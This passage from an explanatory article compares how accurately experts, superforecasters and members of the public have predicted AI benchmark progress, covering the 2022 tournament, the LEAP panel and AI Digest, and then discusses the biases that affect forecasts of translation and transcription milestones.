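The best comparison of experts with other forecasters comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Steinhardt had ranked its experts and superforecasters before the results were in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that have since been settled. Two of these questions concern language understanding, one about MMLU and the other about QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

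| | Experts in the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, as Steinhardt had expected. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public scored only about as well as a participant at the third percentile.

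Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule suited many questions because they concerned things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule.

LEAP has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, but individuals disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

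One early result suggests that the experts are again too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although a reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems.

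By spring 2026 the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did on at least one measure. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most with some experience in AI. Epoch AI's review found the median forecast almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, 7 points too high on another, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. The half of respondents who expected general human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later. Respondents expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion,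 but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Neither these LEAP results nor AI Digest's questions for 2025 cover translation or transcription. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmark scores, revenues, "uplift" and public opinion as topics for the next round. The closest evidence on language is still the tournament's two questions about understanding, where the experts had the advantage. Nobody has asked translators, speech researchers and superforecasters to predict the date of the same language milestone.

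### Which way the biases push language forecasts

Forecasters who don't know about recent results predict dates that are too late. This probably had the largest effect on the 2022 language forecasts, where it could account for errors of several years. Asking for the probability of a milestone within a fixed number of years also makes dates later, by about three years for translation in 2016. If forecasters habitually predicted the same wait each time they were asked, their dates would also be too late once a milestone was close, but there is little sign of this in the language forecasts beyond the use of round numbers.

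Fewer of the known biases make dates too early. Averaging probabilities makes a forecast reach 10% or 20% sooner, which matters to anyone planning for an early arrival. Readers who treat a date for tasks as a date for whole jobs will put the replacement of translators too early. Forecasts can also look more optimistic than the field is when researchers keep their doubts private, as those at ASRU did in 1997.

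Respondents' region, non-response and rounding may bias forecasts of language milestones, in directions that are not known. Region and non-response seem to matter little for forecasts of general human-level AI, but nobody has checked whether this holds for translation or transcription.
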